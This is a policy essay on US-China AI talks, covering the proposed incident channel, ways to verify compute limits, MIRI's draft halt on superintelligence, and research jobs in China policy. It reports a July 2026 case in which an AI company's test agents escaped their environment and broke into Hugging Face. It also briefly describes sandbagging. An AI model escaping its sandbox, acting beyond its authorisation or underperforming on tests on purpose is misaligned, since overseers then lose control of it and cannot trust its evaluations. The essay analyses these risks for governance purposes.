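The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose wording appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese text is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
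| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
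| "Super intelligence" | The leaders "agreed to use the term" | Not mentioned |

Both texts give the same purpose for the dialogue, and both describe the channel as one the two countries have agreed to establish but which does not yet exist. The reference to a "next" exchange implies that both governments consider one to have already taken place, presumably the September talks.

The clearest dispute is over the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry saying it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry did not say that Xi had agreed to use the term, and his government still says "artificial intelligence". For now the two terms should cover the same systems, but that could change if Washington adopts a new legal definition of super intelligence. If an ordinary chatbot helped someone attack a power station, the governments would need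 to know that the channel covered the incident, whichever term they used.

The American wording also changed between May and September. In May, the White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity" (*President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026). In September, both governments used "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The addition of "respect" may matter because Beijing often complains that Washington doesn't treat it as an equal. Liu (2026) compared the two sides' accounts of the May summit and found that Washington had emphasized deals, while Beijing had emphasized a doctrine for the whole relationship.

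In the Chinese text, the two militaries also promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Such a memorandum could matter more in an accident near Taiwan than an AI channel would. The American text records that Trump argued for arms control talks with Russia and China, which the Chinese list does not mention.

### What is confirmed after Shenzhen

In early November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Pre-release testing is the most useful of these measures for catastrophic risk because it could reveal a dangerous ability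 before anyone outside the developer has the model.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but its passage on AI safety and human control begins with what Xi said the countries "should" do. Chinese officials choose such wording carefully, so the difference suggests that Beijing was not announcing a new agreement on AI. Xinhua's account doesn't mention the incident channel.

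Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026) and Rediff both repeated Bessent's claim about military decisions, but they took it from the same interview, so they are not independent sources for it. The White House had not yet published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

Several basic facts about the dialogue and the channel are still missing from the public record:

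- **Who leads each delegation.** Bessent has been the most visible American negotiator, but neither government has publicly named a permanent head of its delegation. In 2024, American participants had wanted more technical counterparts. If the Treasury, whose main business with China is economic, now leads for the United States, the Chinese could make the same complaint.
- **Whether the channel works.** Neither government has announced a test of it or a message sent through it. They haven't said who would answer, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning.
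- **What they have exchanged.** Bessent described what he expected to exchange. Neither side has published a testing method or a list of incidents that it received from the other, and no public account establishes that the dialogue held its planned November session apart from the leaders' meeting.

The two governments may have settled some of these matters in private. Secrecy would be sensible for contact details and weaknesses in particular models, but less useful for the definition of an incident, because companies need to know what to report to their own governments.

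Trump's position did not become much clearer after the meeting. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of SI (ABP Live's *Trump Hails US Economic Boom, Rejects Global AI Curbs*). The next day, he said the United States and China could establish safeguards together, but also that "whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). These statements are compatible if he wants bilateral safeguards that don't slow American companies, but such safeguards would exclude most limits on development.

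### Britain and the EU

Rishi Sunak's government invited China to the first global AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite objections from some British politicians. Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, attended. China signed the summit's declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but the British hosts left China out of some of the second day's discussions.

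The most lasting result of the Bletchley summit is probably the international scientific report on AI safety, whose advisory panel has included an expert nominated by China. The diplomatic consensus did not last as well. China didn't sign the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in 2024. At the Paris summit in 2025, China signed the final declaration while Britain and the United States refused, partly because the British government thought it didn't address national security enough. So whether China signs depends on the text and the host, and a signature is weak evidence that China accepts limits on frontier AI.

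Britain and China also opened a government dialogue on AI in 2025, but little about it is public. Britain can offer technical knowledge through UK AISI, which has already tested Chinese models. But China was not among the ten governments, including Britain, that formed an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. Britain can test released Chinese models without China's help, but it needs cooperation to learn how their developers will handle the next ones.

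The EU discussed AI with China at a high-level digital dialogue in Beijing in September 2023. France went further in May 2024, when Emmanuel Macron and Xi Jinping issued a joint declaration on AI and its governance. Neither the dialogue nor the declaration set up inspections or limits. Europe has some influence through its market, because Chinese companies must follow European law to sell there, but this influence doesn't cover models they use only in China.

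### The G20 in Miami

The next large meeting is the G20 summit, due in Miami on 14–15 December 2026 (Cotidianul, *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale*, 2026). Trump and Xi are expected to meet there again (Ng). The three main subjects on the American agenda are deregulation, energy, and AI and other new technologies (NDTV Profit, *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, 2026).

In September, G20 members agreed on principles for emerging technologies that aim to speed up innovation and investment (IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026)). The United States also planned to press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Britain has reportedly been planning to propose a G20 pact on AI. Such a pact would be much easier to agree if it relied on existing national institutes, because the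 United States objects to new international ones. China would probably prefer a larger role for the UN, so Britain would have to persuade both governments.

### Whether the talks are worth having

American sceptics think that China uses talks to gain time to catch up and to collect information. Talks help China catch up only if the United States holds back measures to keep the talks going. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so the AI talks have not stopped the United States from acting. But the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Washington had frozen some export controls to protect trade talks. If Bessent handles both trade and AI, he could be tempted to freeze controls to protect the AI dialogue too.

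The risk of revealing sensitive information depends on what the delegations discuss. American companies already publish much about how they test models, so exchanging general methods would reveal little. Detailed tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon from a pathogen are more sensitive, since they show which steps are hardest. Unofficial talks also carry a risk. Chinese participants may need approval for what they say, while Western academics usually speak for themselves, so the Western side could reveal more than it learns.

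Some Chinese commentators have the opposite suspicion, that Washington sought the talks because it feared losing its lead (Asia Times, 2026). Cui Fan, a Beijing economist quoted by Global Times, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. His description fits American policy well, and it explains why Chinese officials keep bringing up chips in meetings about safety.

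Another worry is that the talks are mostly for show. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and an analyst told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises. The dialogue also depends on the wider US-China relationship. China refused further nuclear talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and it could suspend the AI dialogue for the same reason.

Supporters can accept much of this and still want a channel. The Straits Times quotes an example from the researcher Christopher LaRoche in which AI agents get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and neither government has a clear way to assure the other that it isn't attacking. A message would help only if the recipient had some reason to believe it.

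Suppose American officials think that an intrusion from China is equally likely to be an attack or an accident, and that Beijing would report 90% of real accidents. If Beijing would also claim an accident in 90% of deliberate attacks, its claim should not change their estimate. If it would lie in only 10% of attacks, a claim of an accident should make them 90% confident that the intrusion was one. Technical evidence sent with the message would make lying harder. Lying would also be harder if officials or scientists already knew each other and could ask awkward questions, which is the most practical argument for holding expert talks before a crisis.

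The sceptics have a strong case against making concessions on chips to secure talks, but a weaker case against the talks themselves. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also quoted by The Straits Times, thinks a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. A warning line can still be useful without either. If one government used it to report an embarrassing incident before the other discovered it, that would be better evidence of progress than another summit.

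## Which AI agreements could be made and checked

The table orders the main proposals by how much a partner's cheating would harm a state that kept its word. A warning line requires little trust, because a government that sends a warning loses little if it never gets one back. A halt to developing superintelligence requires much more, because a state that stopped while its rival secretly continued could end up at the rival's mercy.

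| Agreement | What each side gives up | What the other side has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Some embarrassment | Whether a particular message is true |
| Shared test methods | Some knowledge of testing | Very little, since it can try the methods itself |
| Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups | Some releases and customers | Which models are public, and how well companies guard the rest |
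| Common limits on capability or training | The chance to pull further ahead | Every large data centre |
| A halt to superintelligence | Further progress at the frontier | Data centres, small groups of chips and research |

### A standing dialogue on incidents

The two governments have agreed to set up an incident channel but haven't said how it would work. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body to run one. They wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. The body would:

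- agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents;
- exchange routine information on risks, incidents and domestic rules;
- set procedures for warning the other side;
- review incidents afterwards.

Representatives appointed by each government would lead a coordinating group. Its subgroups of technical officials, company staff and cybersecurity specialists would cover military and civilian matters. They would meet regularly, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Existing defence channels would handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a stray drone.

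Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an earlier IAPS piece, is more specific about the warnings. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers human life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Warnings would be voluntary and contain technical facts, and neither side would use the channel to assign blame. Other channels would handle attacks that clearly came from a state. The channel could connect the US State Department, supported by CAISI, with China's foreign ministry, supported by the Cyberspace Administration.

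Finding the right officials may be harder than agreeing to talk. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single American institution is in charge of evaluating models or negotiating with China about their risks, and China has a similar problem. The former American diplomat Kimmel also recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier talks turned into exchanges of grievances. A narrow agenda would help. Tsinghua CISS suggests dividing the discussion into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the first two match the scope that IAPS proposes.

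### The record of military channels

Godek and Elmgren take their structure from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the American and Chinese defence chiefs signed in January 1998. It provides for yearly meetings of officers on safety at sea, with working groups and special meetings in between, but contains no rules of conduct. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. Officers discussed the collision at a special meeting that September. China cancelled the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in April 2024.

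This is a good precedent for reviewing incidents afterwards but a poor one for reaching anyone during a crisis. The hotlines have also worked poorly in crises. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing-Washington line went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the 2001 collision. Calls on a separate line between the two defence ministries require 48 hours' notice. China did not use that line during Pelosi's visit or when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

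The line between Washington and Moscow worked better. Staff at both ends sent hourly test messages, and the two governments used it during the 1967 war in the Middle East. That supports the IAPS advice to keep an AI channel in routine use. But routine use doesn't solve the main problem, which is that Chinese leaders chose not to answer. Chinese officials might be more willing to use a civilian line that carries only technical facts, because they could do so without appearing to concede anything.

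### A test case from July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, many of them Chinese. By the dates in OpenAI's August technical report and Fortune's coverage of it, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. No incident channel existed then, but one could have carried these messages:

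| When | Washington to Beijing | Beijing to Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 16–19 July, source unknown | A site that hosts Chinese models has had a break-in, and these are the technical traces | Whether Chinese networks had seen the same intruder, and whether a Chinese developer's test could explain it |
| From 20 July | An American company's test agents probably did it, no government is known to have ordered it, and the company is containing them | Whether the agents had also reached Chinese systems |
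| Late August, after the investigations | How the agents got out of their test environment | What Chinese laboratories found when they checked their own |

The messages of 16–19 July would have mattered most, because American officials could have suspected China on those days. The defence line would have been too slow, because a call requested when the attack began would have taken place on the day the attack ended.

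Washington could have sent the message of 20 July only if OpenAI had told it promptly. Chinese companies must report cyber incidents within hours, so Beijing might have learned of a similar case sooner. It is also unclear whether the break-in was serious enough to meet the IAPS definition of an incident. Routine exchanges could have covered it anyway, which is a reason not to limit the channel to emergencies.

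### Tests and standards that rivals could share

Officials also hope to exchange methods for testing models before release. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, examines what such work could reveal to a rival. They rated four areas of research against four risks. The ratings are their own judgements, based on published work and past cases.

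| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up or pull ahead | Reveals other secrets | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an incident | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
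| Evaluations of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Cooperating on evaluations is riskier than cooperating on protocols, partly because testers have to find ways to get the best performance out of a model. Telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and a rival that learned such a technique in a joint test could use it in its own products. Tests for weapons skills can also reveal what the testers know about weapons. The exchange that officials have in mind is therefore one of the riskier kinds of cooperation, unless they share only how to run and report tests and keep the sensitive questions private.

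There is a precedent for sharing a safety technique selectively. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Joint work on verification carries a different danger because one side could build in a hidden flaw and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the verification designs and paying people to find flaws.

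*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* looks at what the two countries already agree on. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) coded the risks and proposed governance approaches in 44 government and company documents, working in the original languages. They graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak, and found strong or moderate overlap on transparent algorithms, reliable systems, consulting many groups and using AI to improve safety.

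These are safe subjects for a first meeting, partly because agreeing on them commits governments to little. Two governments can both want reliable AI, for example, and still disagree about how to test for it. The documents also predate the two most recent versions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which say more about weapons and loss of control, so a count that included them might find more common ground on catastrophic risks.

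### Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups

An agreement to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists would require governments to give up more, since a government might have to stop one of its own companies from releasing a model. Forbidden releases are easy to detect because anyone can see whether a company has published a model's weights. It is much harder to check whether weights are protected against theft, because a government can't show a rival how its companies guard them without also showing the weak points. Bucknall and colleagues propose common security standards that each country would apply in its own way and in private.

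The two governments would first have to decide which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish, and then make their companies comply. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* welcomed a new American executive order on AI risk as something Washington could bring to the talks. But the order's testing process is voluntary, as Asia Society notes, so Washington can't promise that every American company will take part. Beijing has more power over its companies, but it would also lose more by restricting open-weight models, because it gains customers and allies through them.

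### Limits on training, and a halt

China and Western countries could agree to limit what AI models can do or how much compute is used to train them. A limit on abilities addresses the danger more directly, but a model can hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Training compute is easier to measure but is a weaker indicator of danger.

The most ambitious detailed draft comes from MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt that could last decades. Existing AI would stay in use. The main rules are:

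- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site.
- Nobody may do research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check.

Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took almost six times the banned amount of computation and training GPT-5 took 66 times that amount. The limit on chips fits the limit on training fairly well. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would need 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴.

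The draft has to cover every country because a narrower halt would not last. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries stopped, another would catch up in perhaps two years. It provides for sanctions against violators and, if those fail, for disrupting the forbidden project, which brings back the dangers of sabotage.

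Scher and colleagues admit that the halt would give up useful technology and the American lead, risk leaking secrets, and open some routes to authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable and think not halting would be worse. An official who puts the chance at 0.1% would probably reject the halt. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for a halt does not exist.

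### How inspectors would check a training limit

Suppose the two countries ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the problem in two. Inspectors need to know whether the computers a country declared did what it said, and whether it has others that it did not declare. In practice that takes about six steps:

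1. **Declaration.** Each country lists its data centres and AI chips, and keeps records of what they ran.
2. **Counting.** Inspectors compare the list with chipmakers' sales records and with the chips on site, in person or by video.
3. **Location.** A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in cable, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply but can't speed it up, unless he has copied the chip's secret key to a computer nearby.
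4. **Adding up.** Power meters and other sensors show roughly how much computing a site did. Inspectors compare this with the declared total.
5. **Checking the content.** Devices on the site's network record a cryptographic commitment to the data that passes through. This is a short code that doesn't reveal the data but no longer matches if anyone changes it. The country later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. A program that both have reviewed checks it there and reports only whether the run was legal.
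6. **Searching.** Spies, satellite images, whistleblowers and interviews with staff may reveal sites that a country left off its list.

The count of operations has to be very precise. A site with 10,000 H100s running at the same speed as before could complete a banned run in three days, so a yearly visit would not be enough to catch it. The site would do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, and an error of 1% in that total could hide a banned run.

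The methods are also limited in how small a violation they can detect. Baker and colleagues designed theirs to catch the use of thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for three months would do about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times what MIRI's draft allows. A higher limit on training compute would be easier to check but would permit more dangerous models.

### Inspectors and secrets

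An international technical body could employ the inspectors, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. MIRI's draft would also let the United States and China check each other independently. Inspectors could live near the largest sites. The United States has kept resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978, though those inspectors work for their own government.

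Inspectors would see much that a country wants to hide, such as how it secures a site, how its best models work and what its military uses them for. Soviet leaders refused on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other methods that needed no permission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts this history and recommends inspecting only the largest data centres, to protect trade secrets. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't see what it computes, so AI inspectors would need much more cooperation than those agreements required. A country could reduce the risk of exposing secrets by keeping its AI sites away from military equipment.

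### What works now

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Intelligence work, whistleblowers, interviews | Available, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Inspections in person or by video | Available, though intrusive |
| Timing a chip's replies | Not yet in use for export controls, but existing technology would do |
| Security features in chips that record what they ran | Some leading chips have early versions, which a determined state might defeat |
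| Recording devices on the network | Need design, manufacture and testing |
| Power meters that can catch a false declaration | Need research |
| A neutral data centre | Nobody has built one |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute but probably could after five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including fast progress in algorithms and training spread over many small sites. Recording devices might take only months of concentrated work, whereas new security features would have to wait until new chips replace old ones. Rules about AI in weapons would remain very hard to verify even after five years.

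A government that wanted an agreement sooner could accept more intrusive verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access to data centres can often replace missing technology. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording data only where a data centre connects to the outside world, so that nobody has to trust a device beside every chip.

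Governments could start testing verification before there is any treaty. American officials already need to know where exported chips are, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends using checks on their location as a trial for wider agreements. But China may be less willing to accept a verification device later if the United States first used it to enforce export controls.

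Much of this optimism comes from a small group of people. Scher of MIRI also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford and the RAND reports, so the three studies' similar conclusions are weaker evidence than those of three independent studies would be. Also, no rival government has yet tried to defeat a full system of this kind.

### Cheating, thresholds and better algorithms

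A country might cheat by using smuggled chips. The median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. If they were all H100s, 2,500 of them, fewer than 2%, could complete a banned training run in 12 days. Defenders of verification can reply that it doesn't have to catch everything. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of finding a secret site within a year, the site would have a one in eight chance of escaping all three. But the methods are not fully independent, because a small and loyal staff would defeat whistleblowers, interviewers and spies. A better reply is that one run slightly over 10²⁴ FLOP would probably produce a model weaker than the best ones already in use. The country would have to keep cheating for a long time to gain much, which would give inspectors more chances to catch it.

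Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so any threshold is partly a guess. Scher and colleagues argue for setting it low because of this uncertainty and adjusting it later. Adjusting it could be difficult, since each change would reopen negotiations and might favour one country. Arms control treaties avoided some of this difficulty because a missile launcher counted the same every year, whereas training with 10²⁴ operations produces a better model each year.

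Algorithmic progress raises the same objection. If better methods each year triple what developers get from the same amount of computing, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of GPT-5's size in just under four years (3^3.8 ≈ 66). Slowing that progress means restricting research, which is much harder to detect than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. MIRI's draft would let anyone own 16 without monitoring.

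Scher replies that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need enough chips to attract attention. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI, few enough to interview. He lists 28 ways to check on them or discourage them, including rewards for whistleblowers and AI that reviews companies' code. He expects most people would obey a law, and guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed to a tenth of its former pace, the four years would become 38. But Scher calls his guess speculative, and a tenth of the effort could produce much more than a tenth of the progress if those who continued were the best researchers.

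Inspectors could monitor AI that can do research itself more closely than they could ethically monitor people, but anyone with a copy could run it in secret, perhaps on ordinary computers. If a company published the weights of such a model before a halt began, no later agreement could recall them. Governments that want to keep a halt possible would therefore first have to agree to limit open releases.

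## Research jobs and how their work reaches decisions

Most proposals for AI agreements between China and the West come from people who have no power to sign them. These people work at think tanks, universities, research groups and companies, and their ideas reduce the risk of catastrophe only if somebody in authority uses them. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), calls this an "expertise-authority gap" in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

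### China analysts at Western think tanks

A China analyst spends much of the day reading Chinese policy documents, company announcements and technical papers, and comparing them with what people in Washington or Brussels believe. The analyst shares the findings in reports, private briefings and comments to journalists, mostly to inform officials and legislators' staff.

Timing matters a great deal for some research. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury officials had signalled that he and Xi would discuss AI threats from non-state actors. Hass and Chan gave readers the background that week in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*. Other work, such as Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, has no deadline. It sorts measures for military AI into those that make a crisis less likely and those that limit the harm if one happens. A diplomat could build an agenda from that list,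 but would still have to find out what the armed forces would accept.

When research fails to influence a decision, it is usually because officials have already decided, or use only the parts of a report that suit them. Experts from CSET, CNAS and GovAI have testified before the commission that advises Congress on China, according to 80,000 Hours. That commission also proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, so experts can testify before it without having any control over its advice.

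MERICS, in Berlin, is Europe's leading think tank on China. China sanctioned it in March 2021, which barred its staff from travelling to China or doing business there. Analysts barred from the country have to rely more on documents and on meetings held elsewhere.

### Researchers at groups focused on long-term risk

These researchers read many of the same documents, but they can ask questions that no official has asked yet. Some describe what is happening, including the political and economic forces that affect how China deploys AI. Others recommend ways to reduce racing between Chinese and foreign companies. GovAI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Center on Long-Term Risk do this work in Britain.

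Researchers often produce work that no decision-maker is waiting for. MIRI's draft treaty to halt superintelligence development, for example, has no government sponsor and may stay unused unless politics changes. IAPS tries to avoid this problem by writing about catastrophic risk for particular agencies.

Such groups may also have few positions for China specialists. 80,000 Hours is unsure how many they can employ full-time, and suggests contract or volunteer work for people who can run a project with little direction.

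### Translators and organisers of dialogues

A translator of Chinese AI documents has to decide which ones matter and explain how much authority each has. CSET, Stanford's DigiChina project and Ding's ChinAI newsletter all publish translations. Their readers are mostly analysts who don't read Chinese, so one translation can affect many reports.

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, does something similar in its English newsletter. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarised what Chinese scholars published around the May 2026 summit. One of them, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, wrote that China would not accept risk assessments "defined unilaterally by the US". An American official who read that would know not to offer joint testing on terms set only by the US.

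The newsletter warned that these views were not government policy. A hurried reader can miss that warning and mistake the views for policy, and then the translation does harm. A translator who hopes for cooperation may also pick mostly hopeful texts, so readers need some idea of what was left out. Full-time jobs translating texts about AI are scarce, and much of the work goes to contractors.

Organisers of expert dialogues, such as Brookings, CISS and Concordia AI, choose the participants, raise money, arrange travel and interpreting, and draft a statement that everybody can sign. The participants are the main users of this work, and an organiser may never learn whether any of them told a minister about the meeting. Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers now have fewer chances to meet, and that some worry that attending could make later travel or academic exchanges more difficult.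 She suggests meeting online or in third countries.

### Research jobs in China

Technical safety researchers run experiments on models, for example to make them follow instructions reliably or to work out what happens inside them. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai may hire for this work, as may Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

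Engineers at the same company are usually the first to use a researcher's work. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw can get it fixed before release if managers agree. If they don't, the researcher can publish a paper, but that won't stop the release. This is why 80,000 Hours recommends these company jobs only under leaders who already care about the risks. Senior university researchers can also advise on policy, since many departments have close ties to the government.

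Governance researchers at Chinese think tanks write recommendations for ministries, help with standards and meet foreign visitors. They can reach officials more directly than most of their Western counterparts because most of these institutes belong to the state or work closely with it. For example, the dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance chairs the science ministry's expert committee. Other institutes in the field include Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng Yi leads.

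Outsiders cannot see most of the advice, so it is hard to tell when a ministry ignores it. Public comments are a poor substitute. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quoted Wu Xinbo of Fudan as saying that working teams should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. Wu may well believe this, but a Party newspaper has little reason to quote scholars who disagree. Some criticism is still published. Xiao wrote in September that Beijing had not yet set out a clear public agenda for the AI talks.

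### Advisers in companies and analysts in government

A policy adviser in an AI company assesses the risks of a release, comments on draft rules and deals with regulators. Research institutes at Tencent and Alibaba do some of this work, and DeepSeek has advertised compliance jobs such as "AGI Legal Counsel". American and British laboratories rarely advertise policy jobs about China, but an employee could warn colleagues how an announcement will look in Beijing. Advisers have information that outsiders lack. However, companies don't follow their advice when it conflicts with revenue, and confidentiality usually stops advisers from saying so in public.

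Government analysts test models, draft negotiating positions and reconcile the views of different departments. In the United States they work at CAISI and the Treasury, Commerce and State Departments, among others, and in Britain they work at UK AISI. The European Commission's AI Office enforces EU rules on general-purpose models, including Chinese ones sold in Europe.

Government staff are closest to decisions but can still lose out to another department. In November 2026 Bessent played down differences between the Treasury and Commerce over chip restrictions, though he had earlier voiced those differences himself (AsiaOne). Staff turnover is another weakness, because the leadership of American agencies changes with each administration. Asia Society argues that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models and set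 thresholds.

Researchers sometimes take their ideas into government by working there. Oliver Guest, who led the international strategy team at IAPS, moved to UK AISI in 2026. Several CSET researchers joined the Biden administration in 2021, including Saif Khan, who had written about semiconductor export controls. The administration issued its chip controls the following year. Working inside government is a more plausible path to influence than emailing a report, though Khan's new colleagues had their own reasons for wanting controls.

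### Employers, pay and funders

The table gives an example of relevant work from each of the main employers.

| Employer | Country | Example of relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | US | Hass and Chan on AI talks, May 2026 |
| CNAS | US | Study of Chinese open-weight models, 2026 |
| RAND | US | Model of a race to AGI, 2026 |
| IAPS | US | Plan for an incident dialogue, September 2026 |
| CSET | US | Study of Chinese views on language models, 2025 |
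| Carnegie Endowment | US | Analysis of China's safety framework, 2025 |
| GovAI | UK | Qian's work on American claims about Chinese AI |
| UK AISI | UK | Tests of Chinese models, July 2026 |
| MERICS | Germany | Study of China's self-reliance in AI, 2025 |
| Geneva Centre for Security Policy | Switzerland | Comment on US-China agreement about AI risks, 2026 |
| Concordia AI | China | Newsletters on Chinese AI safety, October 2026 |
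| Tsinghua CISS | China | Xiao on the AI dialogue, September 2026 |
| Fudan | China | Cai on cooperation with the US, May 2026 |

Applicants should check each employer's current programme, especially at CSET, Carnegie and MERICS, whose examples are from 2025.

Staff numbers for China work are hard to find. The Chinese think tanks and university departments that 80,000 Hours lists together have thousands of members, but most work on other subjects. Pay is easiest to find for government jobs, though the figures here are not specific to China work. In 2025 a US federal employee at grade GS-13, a common level for experienced analysts, started at about $120,000 in Washington, and UK AISI advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000.

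A small number of funders support much of the Western work on catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave CSET $55 million when CSET opened in 2019, and has also funded GovAI and AI research at RAND. RAND gets most of its income from the US government. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, set up MERICS and remains its main backer. When several of these organisations agree, their conclusions may not be independent, because they may share a donor and perhaps a view of what matters.

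A funder can shape research by choosing which questions to fund, even if it doesn't dictate the conclusions. For example, a defence department might commission a study of how to keep America's lead in AI but never one of whether that lead makes anyone safer.

Government priorities also affect the words researchers use and the findings they publish. The United States has renamed its AI "safety" institutions, and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* interprets this as a change of purpose, because "safety" suggests a danger both countries share, while "security" suggests an advantage to protect. An American researcher who wants officials to read their work now has reason to write about security, even when the danger is shared. In China, an institute that answers to a ministry is unlikely to publish a study showing that the ministry's rules don't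 work.

### The incident channel as a test case

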